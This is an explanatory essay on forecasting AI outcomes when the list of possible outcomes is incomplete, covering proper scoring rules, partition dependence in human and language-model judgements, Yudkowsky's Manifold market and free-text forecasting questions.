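# Forecasting and scoring AI outcomes that cannot all be listed in advance

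## What a probability forecast assumes about the list of outcomes

A probability forecast gives the probability of each of several possible outcomes before anyone knows which will happen. Weather services have long issued such forecasts, and forecasters now make them about elections, epidemics, prices and progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Every probability forecast needs an outcome list, the set of answers to which the forecaster assigns probabilities. Later, someone decides which answer counts as having happened, which is called resolution, and a formula scores the forecast against that result.

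The theory behind those formulas assumes that the list of outcomes is already given. This assumption does little harm in forecasting whether it will rain tomorrow, but it does more in forecasting advanced AI, where the outcome may be one that nobody thought to list or one that the question's wording does not fit.

### Why the probabilities add up to one

Suppose a public ranking of AI models covers only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and does not allow ties. A forecaster predicting whose model will rank first at the end of the year gives Anthropic a probability of 0.5, OpenAI 0.3 and Google 0.2. The list is complete, meaning that one of its outcomes must happen, and the three probabilities add up to one.

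The usual defence of that sum is a betting argument, in which a probability of 0.3 means a willingness to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person believes a statement and its negation to degree 0.51 each. A bookmaker sells this person both tickets for $1.02. Only one ticket will pay out, returning $1, so the buyer loses 2 cents whatever happens. Someone whose probabilities over a complete list add up to 0.95 would also lose money, because at those prices they would sell the full set of tickets for 95 cents and then owe $1.

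Both versions work only if exactly one ticket pays. If the list leaves something out, the whole set may pay nothing, and a person who spends $1 on it can at best break even. The probabilities on an incomplete list should therefore add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that none of the listed answers happens. Forecasters usually assign the shortfall to a catch-all answer such as "Other" or "none of the above", which covers everything not listed.

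### Two ways of scoring a forecast

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the probabilities and the result, where the result is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Lower is better. If OpenAI comes first, the forecast above has a Brier score of (0.5 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78.

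| Company that comes first | Probability given | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | −1.204 | 0.78 |
| Google | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.98 |

The log score depends only on the number next to the answer that happened. The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster shared out the rest: had OpenAI and Google received 0.25 each, a win for Anthropic would bring a Brier score of 0.375 instead of 0.38, and the same log score as before. A larger difference appears at the extremes. A forecaster who gives 0 to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can repair, while the worst possible Brier score is 2. (For yes/no questions many people count only the "yes" term, which halves every Brier score and makes 1 the worst.)

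The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by issuing whatever forecast the scoring method favoured instead of what they thought would happen. He gave an example of ten rain forecasts, covering occasions on which it rained three times, that scored 0.19 on average, where lower is better. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would do best to say 0.3 every time, which would score 0.42. Saying "no rain" with certainty every time would score 0.60, and Brier warned forecasters against trying to beat the system by writing down only zeros and ones.

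### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Statisticians call a scoring rule with the property Brier wanted "proper". Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The log and Brier scores are both strictly proper.

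For the log score on a yes/no question the proof takes a few lines. Let p be the probability of "yes" that the forecaster believes, and q the probability that the forecaster reports. By the forecaster's own lights, the score will be ln q with probability p and ln(1 − q) with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

E(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression as q changes is

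E′(q) = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as p − q. The expected score rises until q reaches p and falls after that, so its only maximum is at q = p, the honest report.

A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a score of −0.611. Reporting 0.9 instead lowers the expected score to −0.765, and reporting 0.5 lowers it to −0.693.

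Many natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the score is the probability given to whatever happened, so that a report of q earns q on "yes" and 1 − q on "no". A forecaster who believes "yes" has probability 0.7 would then expect 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from reporting 1. For the same reason, Gneiting and Raftery reject the linear score, the version of this rule for continuous quantities, "despite its intuitive appeal".

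The log score works the same way on longer lists. Frongillo and Waggoner note in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that a forecaster who believes one distribution but reports another lowers their expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. This is the sum over all answers of p ln(p/q), where p is the probability the forecaster believes and q is the one they report. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. If the forecaster in the ranking example exaggerated and reported 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the expected log score would fall from −1.030 to −1.263, and the expected Brier score would worsen from 0.62 to 0.76.

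A more general result describes all such rules using curves that bend upward throughout the interval from 0 to 1. The forecaster's report picks out a point on the curve, and the score is the height of the tangent line at that point, measured at the right-hand end of the interval if the answer is "yes" and at the left-hand end if it is "no". The expected score is the tangent's height at p, the forecaster's true belief. An upward-bending curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster reports p. Every such curve yields a strictly proper rule, and, apart from some technical conditions, every strictly proper rule comes from such a curve. For the log score the curve is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). According to the short history in *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy found the general form for finite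 lists in 1956. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery later made the result rigorous and extended it to forecasts of any kind of quantity.

The guarantee assumes a risk-neutral forecaster, meaning one who values each point of score equally. *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2010) shows that little is lost by assuming this, because one can adjust the rule for a forecaster whose attitude to risk is known. But Frongillo and Waggoner point out that contests rewarding only the top scorer distort the incentive to report accurately, even when the underlying score is proper.

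### What the proof takes for granted

Writing down E(q) requires knowing every case in which the forecast will be scored and the score in each. So the proof assumes that the question's writer fixed the possible answers beforehand, that exactly one of them will happen, and that people can recognise afterwards which one did. Brier stated part of this explicitly, choosing classes that were "mutually exclusive and exhaustive". Gneiting and Raftery likewise start from a finite number of mutually exclusive events whose probabilities add up to one.

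A scoring rule is therefore proper only relative to a list of outcomes. It gives forecasters a reason to report their honest probabilities for the listed outcomes, but it doesn't ensure that the list contains the right ones. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of an unlisted outcome cannot report that 10%, and if such an outcome occurs, the forecast has no score unless someone adds a rule for that case.

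Things go wrong in three distinct ways, and a remedy for one is often useless against another.

An *unnamed outcome* is one that no answer on the list covers. For example, the list names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the ranking turns out to be open to everyone and a company that nobody had in mind comes first. Adding a catch-all answer makes any list logically complete, but the forecaster must then assign a probability to something they cannot describe.

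An *ill-fitting outcome* matches two answers or none. For example, a question might ask whether a human or an AI will be first to prove a certain conjecture, and then a mathematician and a model prove it together. People can agree on the facts and still disagree about the result because of how the answers are worded. Yes/no questions are just as prone to this problem. They can't have an unnamed outcome, since "no" covers everything that is not "yes", but people can still argue for months about whether what happened counts as a "yes".

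An *uncheckable outcome* is one whose truth nobody will ever learn. For example, if a developer decides against releasing a model, nobody will learn whether criminals would have used it in a major cyberattack. Savage described this problem in 1971, in the closing section of his paper on eliciting probabilities. Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary, reprints long passages of it. In Savage's example, an oil company consults a geologist about a well. If the company will drill regardless, it can score the geologist under any proper rule, but if it drills only when he is hopeful, some of the events "may never be tested precisely because of his advice", and the company cannot literally offer the scoring contract. Savage thought the phenomenon "ubiquitous" and also mentioned the operation that the surgeon did not attempt and the student whom the college did not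 admit. Forecasts of danger from AI seem especially prone to this problem, because people ask for them to decide whether to go ahead.

### Not knowing which, and not having thought of it

Two states of mind can lead a forecaster to give too little probability to something, and only one of them is ordinary uncertainty. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, illustrates both with a firm whose shares stand at $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might come which would take $20 off each share, and does not know whether it will. That is uncertainty, and the owner can put a probability on the lawsuit. A potential buyer has never thought of any lawsuit. That is unawareness, which Schipper describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. (The buyer has in mind a possible innovation, worth $20 a share, that has never crossed the owner's mind, so each is unaware of something.)

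The buyer has no opinion about the lawsuit, which is different from giving it a probability of zero. Someone who gives it zero has considered it and ruled it out. On the standard account that Schipper sets out, a person who is aware of a statement is also aware of its negation, so the buyer, who is unaware of the lawsuit, does not believe that there will be no lawsuit either. Formal models of unawareness are designed to distinguish having no opinion from assigning zero. A forecast over an incomplete list does not show the difference, because the probabilities of the named answers add up to one in either case.

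People can be unaware of a possibility because they have no idea of it, as early industrialists had no idea that their emissions might warm the planet, or because it slips their mind. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson count both as unawareness, since they consider a person aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision there and then, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This definition suits forecasting because a forecaster may know that companies merge and still answer the ranking question without considering that two of the three might become one. Steele and Stefánsson also argue that people can expect to become aware of new things without being able to say what those things will be, because experience teaches them in which situations surprises are common. This is why it is reasonable to put any probability on a catch-all.

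### Splitting an answer and adding one

Awareness growth means coming to conceive of a possibility one had not considered, and it differs from learning a fact. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* gives the example of someone who assigns probabilities of 3/12 to their friend Jan being liberal, 2/12 to centrist and 7/12 to conservative. If they learn that Jan is not a conservative, the standard rule, conditionalisation, is to drop that answer and scale up the others in proportion, which gives 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. This rule cannot be applied when the person learns no fact and only acquires a new concept.

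Sometimes the new concept divides an existing answer, which is called *splitting*. Suppose the person had only "left" and "right", with probabilities 4/5 and 1/5, and now learns to tell libertarians from authoritarians. "Left" becomes "left-libertarian" and "left-authoritarian", and "right" divides in the same way. The finer answers cover the same possibilities as the old ones, so the obvious approach is to divide the 4/5 between the two left answers and the 1/5 between the two right ones. However, splitting a list can change scores even if beliefs stay the same.

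At other times the new concept lies outside everything on the list, and adding it is called *expansion*. The person with "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" thinks of "leftist", which is none of the three. The three old probabilities already add up to one, so any probability for "leftist" has to come out of them. According to *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), the economists Karni and Vierø drew the same distinction in 2013, calling splitting "refinement".

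Whether a new outcome counts as a refinement of the list can depend on whether the list had a catch-all. If the person had given 1/12 to "something else", adding "leftist" would split that answer in two, and the probabilities of the other three could stay the same. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all awareness growth is refinement, a gain in the ability to tell possibilities apart, and that ordinary probability theory can therefore accommodate it. Her opponents hold that catch-all propositions are defective and that the theory needs amending. For a forecaster, the disagreement is about whether "something else" is a real answer, with a probability one can have reasons for, or only a label for where the list ends.

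## Writing the list of outcomes, and how the list changes the answers

The writer of a forecasting question decides how to divide the possible outcomes, and questions about advanced AI rarely have natural divisions. Suppose the question is why a leading AI company might stop releasing new models for at least a month. One writer might offer three reasons: a government order, a safety problem the company found itself, and a shortage of money or computing power. Another might split the government order into orders from courts, regulators and legislatures. The split should not change the total probability of a government order, but people tend to give different totals for the two lists, and psychologists have been measuring this difference since the 1970s.

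### Building a list from yes/no questions

A writer can keep the answers from overlapping, and the list complete, by asking yes/no questions in a fixed order. Did a government order the halt? If not, did the company name a safety problem as its reason? If not, did it name a shortage? Any remaining halt goes in the catch-all. A regulator's order that followed a safety scare counts as a government order because that question comes first. The same event would be classified differently if the safety question came first, so the published rules should include the order of the questions.

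In a 2023 blog post the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak described five worlds that AI might lead to. In "AI-Fizzle" progress soon stalls. AI changes life about as much as the industrial revolution did in the next two, for the better in "Futurama" and for the worse in "AI-Dystopia". In the last two, superhuman AI remakes the world entirely, bringing abundance for everyone in "Singularia" and human extinction in "Paperclipalypse". The five worlds differ in whether progress fizzles, whether civilisation stays recognisable, and whether the result is good.

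The five worlds need no catch-all because every future gets some answer to each question, but the drawback is vague wording. If AI cures most cancers and also keeps several police states in power, one person will call the result Futurama and another AI-Dystopia. A short list of broad answers can thus cover every outcome, but some outcomes will fit those answers poorly. A long list of specific stories has clearer answers but always leaves some outcomes out, and it then matters whether forecasters notice what is missing.

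### The car that would not start

People mostly don't notice what a list leaves out, according to an experiment that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes it again with the main figures. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams of the ways a system can fail, to judge the safety of things like nuclear reactors. The three psychologists drew one for a car that will not start, with six named causes and a seventh branch, "all other problems".

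One group of college students saw the whole tree, and two other groups saw versions with three of the named branches missing. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch on their sheet, and the numbers had to add up to 100. The instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 people) |
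|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other problems" if consistent with the full tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

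People treated the shortened trees almost as though they were complete. In the first, 39 percentage points should have moved into "all other problems", but only 6.2 did, about a sixth. In the second, 14.9 of the 53.3 points that should have moved did. The rest went to the causes still listed, roughly in proportion to their original size, so battery, fuel and engine each grew by a factor of 1.5 or 1.6.

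Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did better. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and gave 6.0% to "all other problems", and sixteen saw the first shortened tree and gave 21.5%, where consistency required 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, but the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", two and a half times what the students moved with the same tree. Expertise therefore seems to have helped, though the groups were small.

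In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failure as a whole to be less likely. A list of AI accidents that leaves out several kinds could therefore lower a forecaster's estimate of the probability of any accident, as well as leave too little probability for the catch-all.

The consistent figures in the last row use the full tree as the standard, so comparing answers with them tests only whether the groups agree. The full tree may itself exaggerate minor causes, such as mischief, by naming them. The experiment shows that the list changed the answers, but not which list gave better ones.

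### Why naming an answer raises its probability

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. For example, people give "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" a higher probability as a cause of death than "natural causes". Tversky and Koehler called splitting a description in this way "unpacking".

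In their theory each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s stands for support. Splitting a description tends to raise its support, because each part calls up reasons that the broad phrase does not.

Suppose a forecaster considers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google separately and finds equal support, say 1, for each topping a ranking. The phrase "not Anthropic" covers the other two but brings less to mind than their names would, so its support might be 1.5 instead of 2. Asked only about Anthropic, the forecaster answers 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4. The answers for OpenAI and Google are also 0.4, so the three add up to 1.2. For a single yes/no question, the formula gives 0.4 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no", which add up to one. Tversky and Koehler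 report this pattern in their experiments, where judgements of two complementary outcomes add up to one and judgements over more outcomes add up to more than one.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether this happens only because people take a list as a hint, reasonably supposing that the experimenter mentioned cancer for a reason. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was random, so it could not be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

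A newer model derives the same pattern without any reference to descriptions. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, people judge a probability by calling to mind N imagined cases and counting, then shade the answer towards one half as if they had seen α further cases on each side. If M answers form a complete list and people judge them one at a time, the total exceeds one by

(M − 2)α / (N + 2α).

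With 10 imagined cases and an α of 1, the probabilities from separate yes/no questions add up to 100% for two answers, 108% for three, and 167% for ten. Anyone who asks a separate yes/no question about each of ten AI outcomes will probably need to rescale the answers.

### The pull towards equal shares

Even when the probabilities must add up to 100%, the list can shift probability from one answer to another. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen surmised that people start by giving every listed event the same probability, which they called the "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little for what they know. The probabilities are therefore "partition dependent", meaning that they depend on how someone divided up the possibilities.

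A simple formula captures the idea, and *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a mixture of this kind. If an event takes up k of the n answers on a list, the probability a person reports for it is

r = w × (k/n) + (1 − w) × p,

where p is the person's underlying belief and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal shares. Take someone who believes that a government order has a probability of 0.2, with w at 0.3. If it is one of four answers, they report 0.215. If the writer splits it in three, so that it takes up three of six answers, they report a total of 0.29.

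Wording alone can change the list people have in mind. In 2003 Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, and others for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two outcomes and the second seven. Ding and Feldman repeated this and several related experiments with 603 Americans, with the analysis fixed in advance, in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025). The last column below gives the w that would produce the averages they found.

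| Event | Median, yes/no wording | Median, list wording | Equal share suggested by the list wording | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 23.75% | 15% | 14% (1 in 7) | 0.15 |
| A sports result with seven possibilities | 20% | 15% | 14% (1 in 7) | 0.08 |
| One of 30 large companies comes top on the stock market | 10% | 5% | 3% (1 in 30) | 0.04 |
| The hottest day is one of five given days | 60% | 71% | 71% (5 in 7) | 0.47 |
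| An applicant gets a job offer | 70% | 50% | 10% (1 in 10) | 0.31 |

The fourth row is the clearest example, because the list wording suggests a share larger than one half and the judgements went up. In the last row, people had an excerpt from a recommendation letter to go on, but the wording still moved the median by 20 points.

The effects were generally smaller than in 2003. Ding and Feldman could not distinguish the difference on the stock market question from chance, and the sports result passed only one of their two tests. They also did not replicate the finding that the wording changes what people choose to bet on. In 2003, 23% took the riskier option under the yes/no wording and 11% under the list wording, compared with 21% and 24% in 2025. They call the replication mostly successful, which seems fair for judgements but overstated for decisions.

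Equal shares alone cannot explain the shifts in the car experiment. They would require a w of 1.02 with one shortened tree and 1.19 with the other. But a w of 1 already means that everyone gave each of the seven branches 14%, and people gave the battery 26%. They must also have forgotten the causes missing from the shortened trees.

Partition dependence also appears when people give a range instead of a single number. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports it in both their lower and upper probabilities. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013) found clear partition dependence in market prices, both in a two-hour laboratory market and in a field experiment on basketball and World Cup football that lasted several weeks. Prices for horse races and for bets on economic statistics fitted the same pattern, though nobody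 had randomly assigned those lists of outcomes.

### Language models and lists

Forecasters increasingly get probabilities from AI models, and these also depend on the list, sometimes in the opposite direction from people's. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three, and asked about each label separately. Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average and to more than one on 159 of the items, much as *Support Theory* predicts for people. Probabilities from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, read from the first word of each reply, added up to 0.71 on average and to less than one on 132 items. Scaling these down to correct for an assumed human bias would therefore have made Qwen's errors worse.

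When asked directly for the probability of "A or B", Jev and Qwen gave less than the sum of their separate probabilities for A and B, by 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen. Putting all the questions into one request changed Jev's answers no more than repeating a request did. A forecaster therefore cannot rely on asking the questions together to make a model's answers add up.

Training can make the problem worse. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) measures how far models' probabilities shift when someone merges some of the options in multiple-choice questions about images. On the questions where it was least sure, the smallest base model scored 16.0, where 0 is perfect. The score was 28.9 after ordinary fine-tuning, 21.3 after fine-tuning with regrouped questions, and 7.8 after training with a method called CORE. Both tests concern classification, where the right answer already exists.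 But if a model's probabilities are inconsistent across three labels, there is little reason to trust how it divides probability among fifteen possible futures.

### Yudkowsky's market

The best-known long list about AI is a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who expects advanced AI to end in disaster, adapted it from an earlier market by Isaac King. In his version, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, people bet on what the reason will be. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An outcome counts as okay only if it achieves at least 20% of the value that the best achievable future would have had, and no human alive at the time dies or suffers another awful fate.

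The list has 15 lettered answers (A to O), a catch-all for "something wonderful" that no option describes well, and one joke. The table gives prices from a copy of the page saved on 25 March 2026, when the market had 559 traders. The last column comes from *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a duplicate with 13 traders that, unlike the original, lets people bet against individual answers.

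| Answer, shortened | Main market, 25 March 2026 | Duplicate, 16 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| J. Training on human data and rewarding kindness just works | 17% | 4% |
| C. Ordinary alignment methods prove easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 15% | 8% |
| M. AI does the alignment research for us | 13% | 6% |
| K. A new, more controllable kind of AI overtakes deep learning | 9% | 20% |
| I. Progress is gradual enough to fix problems as they come | 8% | 10% |
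| Catch-all | 8% | 7% |
| A. Worldwide agreement holds AGI back while humans enhance themselves | 7% | 6% |
| B. A huge effort delays AI until someone solves alignment | 5% | 6% |
| O. Early AI makes civilisation saner and better coordinated | 5% | 6% |
| The joke | 3% | 1% |
| The seven other lettered answers together | about 10% | 22% |

The joke is that if you break "okay" down into many categories without breaking down what each one requires, "Reality is very impressed with how disjunctive this sounds" and gives the okay outcomes more probability. Yudkowsky makes the same point seriously in his notes under the question. He had thought of 15 stories in which things go well, but the answers have no room for all the reasons each is unlikely, and a reader gets 15 chances to overrate one. He had not broken down the bad outcomes in the same detail.

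That objection doesn't apply to the prices, because everyone bets under the assumption that the outcome is okay. The prices divide 100% among the reasons, so adding a sixteenth story could not make an okay outcome look likelier. The list can still distort the division. With 17 answers, an equal share is 5.9%. The catch-all's 8% is close enough to an equal share that it could reflect a considered view about unnamed possibilities or just the presence of one more answer on the list.

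The answers also overlap. Yudkowsky notes that O does not strictly exclude the others, and an AI that helps people coordinate could easily lead to A or B. In July 2025 the page gained a note that E, in which an AI with strange motives happens to leave people well off, does not cover outcomes achieved by careful alignment work. The catch-all includes a warning that its meaning may change if someone adds options, so what traders are buying depends partly on the rule for converting old catch-all bets.

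A second duplicate, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, let users submit the answers. In a copy stored on 12 July 2025, with 349 traders, two of the top three answers promoted the ideas of one user, Krantz, at 15% and 14%, and the third, at 12%, mocked Yudkowsky's worldview. Together they held 41% of the market. Some of the other answers covered possibilities missing from the lettered list, such as that AIs may have weak, humanlike goals (9%). Where the lettered list has A at 7%, users had separate answers for coordination to prevent unsafe AI (6%), humans becoming transhuman first (6%) and AGI never being built (1.9%), which total almost 14%. Splitting an outcome tends to raise its total in this way, but the dates and traders also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

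None of these numbers deserves much weight as a forecast. The main market is open until 2200, so traders have little reason to correct a small mispricing, and as of July 2025 traders on a separate Manifold market put a 29% chance on the main one being annulled. K more than doubles and J falls by three quarters between two copies of the same list. The exercise is more useful for its answers than for its prices, because it showed 15 distinct routes to people who would have thought of three or four.

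### Long lists and long chains

In his notes, Yudkowsky calls the inflated list the mirror image of what he has named the "multiple-stage fallacy". A person commits this fallacy by breaking an outcome into many steps that must all happen, giving each a modest probability and multiplying them, which makes the outcome look very improbable. His standard example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who counted six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about 50% at each and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

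Both cases share a cause. In the formula for equal shares, a yes/no question pulls every answer towards one half. Suppose the pull is mild, with w at 0.1. Ten exclusive ways for something to happen, each with a true probability of 2%, should add up to 20%, but someone who judges them separately reports 6.8% for each, or 68% in all. Six necessary steps, each with a true conditional probability of 95%, should multiply to 74%, but the same person reports 90.5% for each, which multiplies to 55%. The pull raises sums and lowers products, and the error grows with the number of answers or steps.

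Silver's figures need a different explanation, because a pull towards one half does not change an answer of 50%. Passing one stage is evidence that a candidate will pass the next. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.9 probability of passing each stage, or weak, with a 0.1 probability. Judged from the outset, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing each stage, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6%. The actual chance of passing all six is almost 27%, nearly all of it from the case where the candidate is strong. Each probability in a chain has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and people find it hard to imagine that situation fully.

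Defenders of chains can point out that the multiplication is correct whenever the conditional probabilities are, and that a chain lets critics identify which step they reject. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk shows both points. He gave six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5% by 2070. If a pull of 0.1 toward 50% had distorted every figure, undoing it would raise the product only to 5.6%, because most of his probabilities are near 50%, where the pull is weak. Counting the stages is therefore not enough to dismiss the 5%. A critic has to show that particular probabilities are too low, or that granting the earlier premises should have raised the later ones more. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

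Some outcomes really do need many things to go right, so an argument that lists a chain of required steps isn't always fallacious. Other outcomes really can happen in many ways, and a long list of those ways can be the first honest estimate anyone has made. The sign of a flawed argument is unequal treatment, such as listing fifteen detailed ways to succeed and only one bare entry for failure, or requiring six steps for one outcome and none for its rival. Forecasters can correct this by breaking down both sides to the same depth, then estimating the overall probability directly and checking whether the two figures agree.

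### Choosing a format

A yes/no question with its complement suits a decision that depends on one event, such as whether a government will order a halt. The two probabilities are usually consistent. When Ding and Feldman asked people for both the chance that something would happen and the chance that it would not, the average answers added up to about 100% in nine cases out of ten. The exception was the stock market question in its list wording, where the averages were 18% for happening and 75.5% for not happening. The weakness of yes/no questions is that they pull answers towards one half, which matters most for rare events. A writer can counter this by mentioning the wider class, as in "of the eight leading companies, will this one be the first to halt?"

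A few broad answers, like the five worlds, give each possibility a probability large enough for people to think about, and leave little for a catch-all. They suit questions about the general direction of events, but they are little help in deciding how to prepare, and their vague boundaries make it hard to judge later which one happened.

A long list with a catch-all helps people remember more possibilities, and their answers show which specific routes they take seriously. This format suits early exploration, but it is the most prone to every distortion described above. It can also mislead readers, because people who see separate probabilities for parts of an outcome tend to judge the whole less likely than people who see the total. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, this effect persisted despite a graphic designed to prevent it, and most people who had seen the separate figures were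 unaware of the total. Anyone who publishes a long list should print the subtotals.

A forecaster can also combine the formats by first dividing 100% among three or four broad answers, then dividing each answer's share among its finer parts. Since the broad totals are already fixed, splitting one answer into ten parts cannot take probability from the others. I would make this the default for AI questions that need detail, with a catch-all at both levels.

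### Testing a list on two groups

A question writer can test whether a list affects the answers by randomly assigning people to two groups and giving each group a different list. One group sees "government order" as one of four answers, and the other sees it split into three of six answers. If the first group gives it 20% and the second gives the three parts 30% in total, splitting it has raised its probability by 10 points. The equal-shares formula can correct for this effect. The weight w is the difference in reports divided by the difference in equal shares, 0.10 / (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.4. Solving for p, the underlying belief, gives about 17%, which is lower than either group reported.

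The correction assumes that the extra answers raised the figure only because there were more of them. They may also have reminded people of a real possibility, such as a court blocking a release, in which case the higher figure is better informed. A third group can separate the two explanations. It gets the short list, but with the broad answer worded as "a government order, whether from a court, a regulator or a legislature". If its figure is close to 30%, the reminder raised the estimate, and the writer should keep the detail. If it stays near 20%, the number of answers raised the estimate.

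The groups have to be large. The 2003 experiments that Ding and Feldman repeated had between 42 and 144 participants each, and most of the effects shrank by half or more when 603 people took part. With 50 people in each group, a writer would usually miss a shift that small. Separate groups are also better than showing the same people both lists, because earlier answers influence later ones. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for expert surveys that estimates this carryover together with the pull towards equal shares, so that an analyst can remove both.

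For quantities, such as the date of an event or the cost of training a model, subtraction removes part of the pull towards one half. If an expert separately gives the probabilities that the cost will be below $1 billion and below $5 billion, each answer includes the same w/2 term from that pull. Subtracting the first answer from the second cancels this term and leaves the probability that the cost will fall between the two amounts, multiplied by 1 − w.

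## Asking without a list: free-text answers and open-ended ranges

A question writer can also avoid these distortions by not showing forecasters a list. When the outcome is a name, such as the company that tops a ranking, forecasters can type an answer and state how confident they are, and a judge later decides whether the answer matches what happened. When the outcome is a number or a date, forecasters can spread their probability along a scale and put some of it beyond either end. Neither format needs an "Other" option, but unnamed outcomes still have some probability, and the scoring determines whether forecasters have any reason to report it.

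### Questions made from old news

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to forecast in free text. They needed many questions with known answers about events after the model's training data ended. They started with about 248,000 news articles from five outlets, published between June 2023 and April 2025. One model wrote three questions about each article, each with some background, a resolution date and an answer of one to three words copied from the article. A second model discarded questions that the article did not settle, kept the best one per article and rewrote passages that gave the answer away. Before this rewriting, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word. After a filter removed questions with numeric answers or early resolution dates, 52,183 of the 744,963 questions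 generated (7%) remained. A typical one asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

The team then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. They tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from five other outlets, and gave it news passages published at least a month before each question's resolution date. It answered 33% correctly, and some larger models got more answers right. But its average score, which also takes confidence into account, beat that of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

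Chandak and colleagues want free text to capture "unknown unknowns", and one of their examples is the question of which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% in. A free-text answer can name a company that no list would have included. But much of the surprise is that the government buys such stakes at all, and the question already contains that information. The new idea comes from a model that wrote the question after reading the article, and the forecaster only fills in a name. About 45% of the answers in the training data are names of people and 20% are locations. Free text therefore helps when somebody has thought of the question but not the answer, and hardly helps with questions nobody thought of.

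### Is it best to be honest?

The forecaster gives one answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The score, where higher is better, is

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer matches the truth,
- −q² if it does not.

Giving no answer, or any answer with zero confidence, scores 0. During training, the model predicted which country would face a new 25% US tariff. It first answered South Korea with 85% confidence, later South Korea with 60%, and finally China with 30%. The correct answer was India, so all three were wrong, but the score improved from −0.72 to −0.36 to −0.09 as its confidence fell.

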